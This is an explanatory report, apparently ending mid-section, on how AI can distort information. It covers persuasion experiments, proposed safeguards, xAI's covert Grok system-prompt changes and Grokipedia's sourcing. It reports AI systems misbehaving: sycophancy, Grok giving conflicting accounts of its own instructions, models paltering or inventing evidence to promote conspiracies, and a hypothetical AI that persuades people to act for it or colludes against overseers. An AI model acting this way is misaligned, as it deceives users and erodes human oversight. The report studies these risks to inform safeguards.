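# Proposed safeguards against AI manipulation of information: decentralised control, transparent reasoning, human decision-makers and cooperative design

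## How AI could control information, and four proposed safeguards

AI manipulation of information is the shaping of people's beliefs through AI systems in ways they do not notice or would not accept. The concern has grown as chatbots and AI search take over work that newspapers, reference books and search engines used to do. *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek's background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, reports that use of AI search tools doubled within a year. By December 2025, 24 per cent of the general population used them weekly, as did 40 per cent of adults aged 18 to 24. Most people who use chatbots rely on the same few products. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Anyone who can alter the answers of one such product reaches millions of people in private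 conversations.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. A persuader gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while a manipulator uses deception to avoid that inspection. An AI system can do either in the same fluent tone, and most experiments measure only how much opinions changed.

Four safeguards come up often in this debate: spreading control among many parties, making AI systems show their reasoning, keeping humans in charge of decisions, and designing AI systems to cooperate rather than split into rival factions. How much each could help depends on who distorts information and how.

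### Routes of distortion

Researchers have studied conversation more than any other route. A chatbot can answer each doubt as soon as a person voices it, with many facts that bear on that doubt. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. Much of this advantage seems to come from speed and volume. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system that had to reply at human speed and length.

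An AI system can influence people through what it selects and omits, without arguing for a view. When somebody asks a chatbot about a tax proposal, the system picks a few sources, condenses them and leaves out the rest. Şimşek notes that people are nearly twice as likely to follow a link to a source when Google shows no AI summary, so for many readers the summary is all they see. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports experimental evidence that such summaries shift opinion.

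A provider, meaning the company or body that trains an AI model or offers it to the public, can control information more directly. Steering is a deliberate change by a provider that pushes a system's answers towards a chosen view or aim. Hidden steering is steering that the provider does not disclose to users. The easiest way to steer a chatbot is through its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, which users usually do not see. Heavy-handed instructions are easy to notice, as when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began in May 2025 to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. A provider can also change how it trains the model or which sources the chatbot consults, and those changes are harder to spot.

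In January 2024, automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire and urged them not to vote in the presidential primary. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show that AI has made such material very cheap to mass-produce, while tracing it and correcting the record still take time and money. The paper calls the result an epistemic flood. It can affect institutions as well as voters, since one person with a chatbot can send an agency thousands of distinct, plausible comments on a draft regulation, and its staff have limited time to read them.

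AI systems can form a feedback loop, in which the output of one becomes a source for another. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generates part or all of about 9 per cent of US news articles. Other AI systems can then retrieve those articles as sources or learn from them in training. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. If a mistake passes through two or three systems, a reader may see what looks like agreement among independent sources.

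### Three possible manipulators

The provider, an outsider and the model itself could each use most of these routes, and a safeguard that stops one of these actors may do nothing to stop the others.

A provider has the advantage of reach, because it can alter every conversation with one edit to a system prompt. Its motive need not be political. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), 1,035 people in the United States asked chatbots with hidden incentives everyday questions about money, health, careers and relationships. Some incentives were commercial, while others were to extract personal data or make the user dependent on the chatbot.

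Outsiders are people or organisations with no say over how a model works, such as political parties, foreign governments, fraudsters or advertisers. They can rent an ordinary model and tell it what to argue. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes American campaigns that were trying out AI text messages before the midterm elections, mostly to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Outsiders can also publish material in places and forms that chatbots are likely to pick up and repeat, which is called generative engine optimisation.

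AI can also influence what people believe without anyone ordering it to. Training can give a model a political lean that its provider never chose, perhaps one that many models share. It can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to think. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, recall that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had begun to flatter users and validate their anger and doubts. In the most extreme case, a model pursues an aim of its own. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes the fear that an AI system could persuade people to act for it before it can act in the world by itself.

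The health trials in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) help to separate the effect of a model from the effect of whoever instructs it. Some participants talked with a model explicitly instructed to steer them, some talked with a model without such instructions, and some read flip cards. Participants in the first group reversed their beliefs more often than those in the other two. The model without such instructions was less likely than the flip cards to harden a belief that people already held, so the trouble, at least on health, came from the instructions.

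### What the experiments measured

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether a chatbot can talk people into a falsehood as easily as out of one. The 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The first three experiments came out in January 2026 under a bleaker title, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

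The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that had lost almost all its safeguards through extra training. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the chatbot argued for the conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards intact, had about the same effect, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. People also thought better of the chatbot's arguments when it had argued for the conspiracy than when it had argued against it.

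Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, the case against the theory shifted belief by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of people, while the case for it did so in only 7 per cent. The effect of the false claims was also reversible, at least straight away. After a second conversation corrected them, average belief was 5.8 points lower than at the start.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed close to its earlier size, at 11.0 points. The remaining rise came largely from what Costello and colleagues call paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. The chatbot picked suggestive facts and left out their context. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately may find little to correct.

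In the fourth experiment, four models that were then among the most advanced had explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused the task or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Refusals like these protect people from an outsider who rents the model, but offer little protection from the provider, which decides in training what the model will refuse.

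Experiments that record only opinions are a poor guide to what people will do. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants draft mock social media posts. After the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, the share of people ready to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the chatbot was instructed to argue for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and chance could account for each of those rises. It fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly did not follow the instructions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured real acts among 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and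 19.7 in another. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures, and the effect on signing was strongest among people who already supported the cause.

All these participants had agreed to discuss a set subject with a chatbot for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to hidden steering in ordinary life. They built a chatbot service and had people use it for four weeks, both for set tasks and for whatever else they liked. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of those users to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The second group used an unmodified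 chatbot. The third group did too, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift votes by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

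Part of the reason was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The hidden instruction led it to do so in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users in the first group never saw a mention, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. The mentions were also brief, and users who were likely to get more of them did not change their views more. Users still rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a provider that pushed a view harder would risk losing customers.

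The result is reassuring about one kind of steering, in which a chatbot slips an argument into a conversation about something else. It is weaker evidence about people who ask about the steered subject themselves. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to half of them. The instruction moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and much of the effect remained three weeks later. The main experiment also changed only the system prompt, whereas a provider could retrain the model or feed it slanted sources.

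Despite the laboratory results, Tadepalli finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. Velez and colleagues point out that only about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched on elections, but they add that even small effects could matter in a close race. None of the experiments covers years of use, or a population in which nearly everyone consults the same few systems.

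### Effects that build up over time

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three mechanisms by which AI could weaken a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs. The first is persuasion and manipulation, which the paper takes to include unintended harms such as sycophancy as well as deliberate misuse. The second is cognitive offloading, in which people hand mental work over to a tool and may lose the ability to do it themselves. The third is feedback loops, among AI systems and between AI systems and people, which narrow the range of ideas that both draw on.

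*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials that support the offloading mechanism. Guingrich and colleagues describe a special case, belief offloading, in which a person lets an AI system decide what they believe. By their definition, the person must adopt a belief at least partly because of what the system said, reason or act on it, and keep doing so later and in other settings.

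Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. The chatbot suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and eventually identifies with a "posh" set, although their own convictions might have led them to Aldi, which is cheaper. If one model gives the same suggestion to millions of people, a small change in that model can move them all in the same direction. An experiment on persuasive conversations would not detect this, because nobody tried to persuade the newcomer of anything.

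When many people rely on one source, the majority can be less likely to reach the right answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point to a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that each of *n* people answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, that *p* is greater than ½, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then approaches 1 as *n* grows. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 101, it is about 0.98. If all 101 people instead copy their answer from one chatbot that is right with probability 0.6, the majority is also right with probability 0.6, and asking another thousand people who use the same chatbot doesn't improve it. People have always shared sources to some degree, but a newspaper's errors are public, so rivals can point them out.

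Yang and colleagues expect the mechanisms to amplify one another, though they also think AI could greatly improve how people reason. Data from Costello and colleagues only partly support the pessimistic view. People who trusted AI more shifted their views further in either direction, as one would expect if relying on AI makes people easier to sway. However, frequent users of AI were harder to sway.

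### The four safeguards

Decentralised control means that no single system, company or government decides what information people receive. Governments and other large buyers would use several providers, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend for public procurement, and platforms would share decisions about content with people outside the company. This mainly guards against manipulation by the provider. A steered chatbot does less harm if people can compare it with others, and rival companies have a motive to expose it. An outsider would also have to corrupt several systems instead of one. Condorcet's theorem applies to AI systems as it does to people, so the benefit depends on the systems' errors being independent. The danger is correlated failure, in which several systems go wrong in the same way at the same time because of a shared cause, such as the same training data.

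Transparent reasoning means that a system explains how it reached an answer, so that others can check it. The duty falls mostly on providers, who have to build systems that can do this, and on organisations that use AI for decisions, which have to keep records. Marchal and colleagues call for answers that people can test and for technical records of where information came from. The safeguard is aimed at hidden steering by a provider and at models with a bias or an aim of their own. It therefore requires a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the answer rather than a plausible story made up afterwards. To guard against paltering, the explanation must also say what the system left out. Outside audits can provide some of this information without any explanation from the system. Velez and colleagues, for example, suggest asking a chatbot the same questions repeatedly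 and watching for a political shift in its answers.

A human in the loop is a person who must approve what an AI system does, or who can change or stop it. Organisations that use AI, such as newsrooms, platforms, courts and public agencies, would be responsible for providing this person, and a legislature can make this a legal duty. The main purpose is to catch the model's own errors and aims before they have consequences. A reviewer can also hold back an outsider's mass-produced material before it is published. Review offers less protection against a provider that steers its system if the reviewer also relies on that system for information. Its effectiveness depends largely on whether the reviewer has the time and knowledge to disagree, because people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, which is known as automation bias.

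Under cooperative design, developers and companies that run many AI agents together would train and arrange them to share information and settle disagreements across factions. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often alongside other agents, and a faction is a group of agents that favour one another because they share a label or an origin. Agents in a faction might pass information only to their own side, or give their users conflicting versions of events. The safeguard is mainly meant to prevent manipulation by models acting together, though it would also hinder a provider or an outsider who set many agents against everyone else's. A related method, bridging, addresses divisions between people by selecting content rated well by those who usually disagree. Cooperation also risks collusion, in which AI systems work together against the interests of the people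 they are meant to serve or the people who are supposed to check them. To get cooperation without collusion, developers have to build agents that work well together and still report one another's faults.

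## Grok and Grokipedia under one company's control

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, trains the Grok chatbot and runs X, the social network where Grok answers users in public. Since October 2025 it has also published Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. A single owner can therefore change the chatbot's answers, the encyclopedia's contents and the record of what the chatbot told people. xAI offered transparency as a remedy after a scandal in May 2025, and its conduct since then gives some idea of how far transparency can make up for concentrated control.

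### The incident of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and the number of times HBO had renamed its streaming service. When users complained, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject. The propaganda researcher Renée DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, points out that Donald Trump had just announced refugee status for a group of white South African farmers. Musk had often promoted the genocide claim.

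Grok gave conflicting accounts of its own instructions. It told some users that it had been instructed to treat the genocide as real, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), but when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered no. On 15 May it also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The temporary prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives", and The Decoder suggests that Grok may have applied this to the Holocaust too. xAI did not confirm a link. If there was one, an instruction about one subject distorted answers about another that its author may not have considered.

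xAI gave its explanation on 16 May. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed the company's review process and broken its internal policies, and it did not say who was responsible. It made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees changing a prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

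The company had given much the same explanation three months earlier. In February 2025 Grok briefly had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had acted without approval. Google has also overridden its users in secret. DiResta recalls that in early 2024 its image generator added ethnic diversity to pictures even when people had explicitly asked for white Founding Fathers. Google paused the feature and apologised.

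Outsiders caught the May change within a day. *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler documented it on 14 May, other journalists reproduced it, and Sam Altman, the head of rival company OpenAI, mocked it on X. This is roughly how decentralised control should work, but the change was unusually easy to spot because Grok's replies were public and absurdly off-topic. A slight change in how it answered questions about South African politics in private conversations would have been much harder to notice. The Decoder also reports that X appeared to have deleted the replies afterwards, which an independent platform would have had less reason to do.

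### What became of the promises

xAI did publish the prompts. In a comparison of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited it with regularly releasing the full text for Grok's main products, under a licence that lets anyone inspect and reuse it. The institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, found no such transparency for Google DeepMind's Gemini or Meta's Llama. By November 2025, then, xAI was ahead of at least two much larger competitors.

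xAI's published record of Grok's system prompts had already proved incomplete once by then. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, and xAI blamed a line in the system prompt that told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the "politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison could not find that line in the history of the prompts published on GitHub. xAI was copying prompts there by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use.

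Since then the updates have stopped. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's list of public projects on GitHub showed that the company had updated two other projects that month but had last updated the prompts on 18 November 2025. It had released a new flagship model, Grok 4.6, in August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). Unless the new model runs on instructions last revised nine months before its release, the public text is out of date. The page still describes the texts as the prompts for the Grok assistant and the Grok account on X, so a visitor who overlooks the date could easily think they are current.

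The other two promises, stricter review and a monitoring team, are harder to assess because they concern procedures inside the company. Neither measure prevented the antisemitic replies, which came less than two months after xAI announced both. The measures may have stopped other incidents that nobody outside the company heard about.

### What a published prompt can and cannot reveal

A published prompt lets outsiders read a provider's standing instructions word for word. GitHub keeps every earlier version, so a reader can also see which line changed and when. An order to bring up South Africa in unrelated conversations would have stood out at once. Researchers who have access to the model without its usual prompt can also ask the same questions with and without a suspicious line and measure the difference. These checks don't rely on the chatbot's own account of its instructions, which varied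 between conversations in May 2025.

However, much of what shapes an answer does not appear in the system prompt. A model acquires many of its leanings from its training data, which xAI has not disclosed. The company can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples until it tends to give certain answers.

Something like this may have happened after the February incident. xAI removed the instruction that had protected Musk and Trump, but Grok's answers about them stayed softer than before. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier statements that the two men were major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder infers that xAI may also have been using other controls, such as fine-tuning. When someone called for transparency about those too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point." The evidence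 is circumstantial, since updates can change a model's answers for innocent reasons.

Retrieval rules, which determine what a chatbot looks up before it answers, can also sit outside the prompt. The February instruction to ignore certain sources was a retrieval rule written in the prompt, where users could find it. If xAI had put the same rule in its search software, Grok would have given much the same answers, but the rule would not have appeared in the published prompt.

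Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use. Automatic publication would close the gap that Willison found, but the company would still control the publishing software. An outside auditor with access to the running system could check whether the published prompt matches the one in use. Without such access, people can only keep testing the chatbot's answers, as Velez and colleagues recommend. Such tests can show that the answers have changed, but not why.

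DiResta accepts that an AI company will always build some values into its product and asks only that it do so openly. She wants dated versions of system prompts, disclosure whenever a company manually adjusts a model in response to the news or an executive's decision, and audit trails for outputs. Disclosing manual adjustments would cover fine-tuning, where published prompts are least informative. A proposal in the United States would go beyond voluntary disclosure and treat hidden steering as deception. In May 2025, DiResta warned that xAI's plan might be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk. The updates did end, though SpaceXAI's reasons are unknown.

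### An encyclopedia written by Grok

Grokipedia went online on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, according to Fortune (2025), compared with more than 7 million in the English Wikipedia. Grok writes and revises the articles, and readers can only suggest corrections for it to consider. Volunteers write Wikipedia, which keeps a public record of every edit. Musk had long accused Wikipedia of left-wing bias and presented Grokipedia as the truthful alternative.

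Much of Grokipedia's text came from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 99.8 per cent of the site in the three days after its launch. They matched articles to Wikipedia by title, split both versions into short passages and used a language model to score how similar the passages were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. About 56 per cent of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these scored 0.90 on average. The rest averaged 0.77, but some of these also contained copied text. An article on an Indian power station, for example, lacked the notice but reproduced Wikipedia's ungrammatical statement that the plant was "Commissioned on 1996".

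Grokipedia's sources differed from Wikipedia's more than its text did. Wikipedia's editors maintain a list of frequently discussed websites, graded by reliability. Generally reliable sites supplied 12.7 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7 per cent of Grokipedia's, while generally unreliable sites supplied 2.9 and 5.4 per cent. At least one blacklisted site appeared in 0.6 per cent of Wikipedia's articles and 5.5 per cent of Grokipedia's, including 21.7 per cent of Grokipedia's articles on controversial topics. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

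These comparisons favour Wikipedia somewhat, because its own editors drew up the list and discourage one another from citing the sites at the bottom of it. Grokipedia also had nearly twice as many citations, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores that combine several expert ratings. Wikipedia still did better, with sources in the upper part of that scale making up 27.4 per cent of its citations, compared with 21.3 per cent of Grokipedia's. Neither measure covers most of the sources the two sites cite. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a business linked to Wikipedia, though he carried out the study independently.

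Grokipedia's most unusual sources were conversations with Grok itself. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to chats that X users had shared publicly. One was cited for a claim in the opening section of the article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. In that chat, a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and Grok had described the results as partly solid and partly speculative. The article repeated one of the claims without that warning, and readers would have to follow the footnote to learn that it came from a loaded question.

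Later data suggest that the difference in sourcing has lasted. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, revised October 2026) compares nearly 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of heavily edited articles collected in September 2026. News reports accounted for 43.5 per cent of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9 per cent of Grokipedia's. The share of academic sources was about 2.7 times as large in Wikipedia as in Grokipedia, while the share of material from private individuals, such as social media posts, was 4.9 times as large in Grokipedia.

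The finding on academic sources seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found more academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains than among Wikipedia's, but the two studies counted different things. Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified each work that an article cited, so a scholarly book counted as academic even if the link led to Google Books. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted by website, which misses many such books, and Wikipedia relies heavily on them. The categories used by Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe types of source and don't measure whether a source is accurate.

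### Measuring political slant

If Grokipedia had corrected a left-wing bias, its articles should differ from Wikipedia's in a consistent direction. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles*, looked for such a pattern in 17,790 pairs of articles drawn from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited. They combined eight measures of similarity into one score, and the pairs fell into two groups. In 34 per cent of pairs, the Grokipedia article closely resembled the Wikipedia one. In the other 66 per cent it diverged, and those Grokipedia articles were longer on average than their Wikipedia counterparts (8,983 words compared with 6,915) but had fewer references per thousand words (21 compared with 35).

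Mohammadi and Yasseri estimated each article's political leaning by averaging existing dataset scores for the news outlets it cited. The average was nearly the same for both articles when their text was nearly the same. When the articles diverged, Grokipedia's sources leaned further right on average, although many individual articles shifted left. The shift was largest for religion, history, and literature and art.

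Even so, the news sources on both sites remained mostly left-leaning. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Yasseri and Mohammadi, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports the average lean of the outlets that the divergent articles cited most. On a scale where 100 per cent is as far left as possible, Wikipedia's outlets averaged 31 per cent and Grokipedia's 25 per cent. These figures fit neither Musk's promise of a thorough correction nor the view of Grokipedia as a digest of right-wing media.

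The method doesn't show why an article cites a source, so a citation to a left-leaning newspaper may be there to attack its reporting. It also covers only news outlets, and heavily edited articles are more contentious than most. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (2026) examined the text itself on controversial topics. Articles in the two encyclopedias became less similar further into the text, so a reader who compares only the opening paragraphs could miss much of the difference. Grokipedia also had a stronger tendency to prioritise right-leaning content.

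Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, used AI models to judge whole articles. They collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. Grok, Claude, Mistral and DeepSeek rated every article on a five-point scale from strongly biased against the politician (−2) to strongly biased in favour (+2), with 0 as neutral. The instructions defined neutrality in terms close to Wikipedia's own policy. Overall, 39 per cent of the ratings of Grokipedia articles indicated bias, compared with 29.7 per cent for Wikipedia.

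| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek | 84.2% | 89.7% |

All four judges, including the model that writes Grokipedia, rated Wikipedia neutral more often than Grokipedia, but their estimates of how common bias is varied widely. Claude rated most articles on both sites as biased, while DeepSeek rated nearly all of them as neutral. All four gave the same rating only about 24 per cent of the time. The ranking of the two encyclopedias is therefore much more reliable than the reported percentages.

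Vlahos and colleagues then related the ratings to expert assessments of each politician's party on nine dimensions, including economic policy, immigration and gay rights. They used a regression to estimate the effect of each dimension while holding the others constant. For each standard deviation that a party stood further to the economic right, Grokipedia's article on the politician scored 0.22 points more favourably, while Wikipedia's articles showed no significant effect. For each standard deviation that a party was more liberal on gay rights, Wikipedia's score rose by about 0.08 points and Grokipedia's fell by about 0.10. These effects are modest on a scale from −2 to +2.

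Vlahos and colleagues repeated the ratings for 100 pairs without the definition borrowed from Wikipedia, which might have favoured that site, and 86 per cent of the ratings stayed exactly the same. The lack of human raters is a more serious weakness. Earlier research has found that most leading models lean left of centre, and models with that lean could rate an even-handed article on a conservative as flattering. Grok's rating of its own encyclopedia is only weak evidence against this explanation, because some evaluations also place Grok on the left and its ratings showed the smallest difference between the sites.

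### The case for a rival encyclopedia

Musk's complaint about Wikipedia has some support. Researchers have found a modest left-leaning slant in its early political articles, though the slant faded with time. More recent work found that its articles tended to link right-of-centre public figures with more negative sentiment than left-of-centre ones. Its editors are disproportionately young, white, male and Western. In their audit, Vlahos and colleagues found a fair amount of bias in Wikipedia, though they found more in Grokipedia. Someone who wants control over information to be spread widely has reason to be uneasy about one dominant encyclopedia, even if its volunteers behave well.

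An AI-written encyclopedia can also do some things better. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) credits Grokipedia with finding details in obscure corners of the internet. Triedman and Mantzarlis note that its article on the Canadian actress Ellen David turned a bare list of films into readable prose with a table of her roles. Competition may have helped Wikipedia too. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe Leung and Strumpf's study of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, which found that articles with a Grokipedia counterpart later received more views and more human edits. The increase in editing was largest for articles that differed most from their Grokipedia versions.

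The benefit of a second source depends on its independence from the first, as Condorcet's theorem implies. Where Grok copied Wikipedia, it copied the errors too, so a reader learns nothing from the two sites' agreement. *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) contrasts Musk's claim that the site would far exceed Wikipedia's accuracy with Grokipedia's copied text and faulty citations. The rewritten articles are more independent of Wikipedia but have weaker sources.

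Critics also argue that Wikipedia's biases are easier to fight. An editor who thinks an article is unfair can change it, object on its discussion page and appeal to written rules, and anyone can read the whole dispute. In Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), Mohammadi says that AI generation changes how and where bias enters and often makes it less visible. Grokipedia does let anyone check Grok's citations, and articles that carry the Wikipedia notice include a public log of Grok's changes to the original. But Triedman and Mantzarlis found no such log on the other articles, which include 93 per cent of those on controversial topics. Wikipedia's openness doesn't guarantee fairness, since the people with the most time and the best command of the rules can win disputes there.

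A more basic weakness appeared in 2026, when for about five months readers who found an error in Grokipedia had no means of getting it corrected. Guyot's *Grokipedia ne répond plus* (2026) reported in August that apparently no article had changed since 24 April. Readers' corrections were piling up, Grok had stopped examining them, and the company offered no explanation. Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026) drew attention to the silence around the stoppage. At the end of September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was checking some entries and processing suggestions again. Wikipedia, by contrast, has many editors who can correct an article without waiting for a company to act.

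Grokipedia's changes also limit what the studies can establish. Triedman and Mantzarlis and Mohammadi and Yasseri both examined the first version. By March 2026, when Vlahos and colleagues collected their articles, the average length of the politicians' biographies had fallen from about 15,500 words to 6,500 in a second version. Much of the text that Mehdizadeh and colleagues collected in September probably dated from before the stoppage.

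### Grokipedia as a source for other chatbots

People who never visit Grokipedia can still receive its contents through another company's chatbot. In early 2026 the search-marketing firm Ahrefs put 13.6 million prompts to ChatGPT and found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 responses (about 1.9 per cent) and the English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (about 21 per cent). beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*, which relays these figures from The Verge, adds that the Grokipedia citations appeared mostly in answers to obscure factual questions. Users are least likely to know those answers already, and there may be few other sources to contradict a mistake.

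Estimates of how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia vary widely. According to Storyboard18, the marketing firm Profound found that Grokipedia made up only 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's daily citations. Ahrefs counted responses that cited Grokipedia at least once, whereas Profound counted individual citations, and one response can contain many. That is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference by itself, so the two firms probably also tested different questions. Ahrefs found far fewer references in other AI tools: about 8,600 answers from Google's Gemini, 7,700 from Microsoft's Copilot, 567 from the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results, and two from Perplexity.

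ChatGPT often listed Grokipedia among the first sources for an answer, while AI Overviews usually included it as a supplement alongside several others. Ahrefs suggests that AI Overviews depend heavily on ordinary search results, where Grokipedia ranks well below Wikipedia. ChatGPT seemed comparatively unlikely to cite Wikipedia, but the same was not true of Grokipedia.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* quotes an analyst who found that ChatGPT, AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode all began to recommend Grokipedia less often in late January or early February 2026, just as it lost visibility in Google's search results. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Google's search ranking influenced all three products. If so, a change at Google reduced Grokipedia's reach even in ChatGPT, which is made by a competitor, OpenAI. That would have limited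 a source with known problems, but a mistaken or biased ranking could spread through several chatbots in the same way.

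## The US proposal to treat hidden steering as deception

xAI published Grok's system prompts by choice and could stop updating them by choice. A legal duty would be harder to abandon. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, proposed to treat hidden steering as a deceptive business practice. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies to companies that market AI systems, and the public had until 31 July to comment on it.

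The proposal stems from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025 and which sought a national policy on AI in place of differing state laws. According to the FTC's announcement (2026), the order directed the Commission to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The proposal therefore combines a warning to companies that secretly steer their systems with a claim that federal law overrides any state law that makes them do so.

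### Steering and the test for deception

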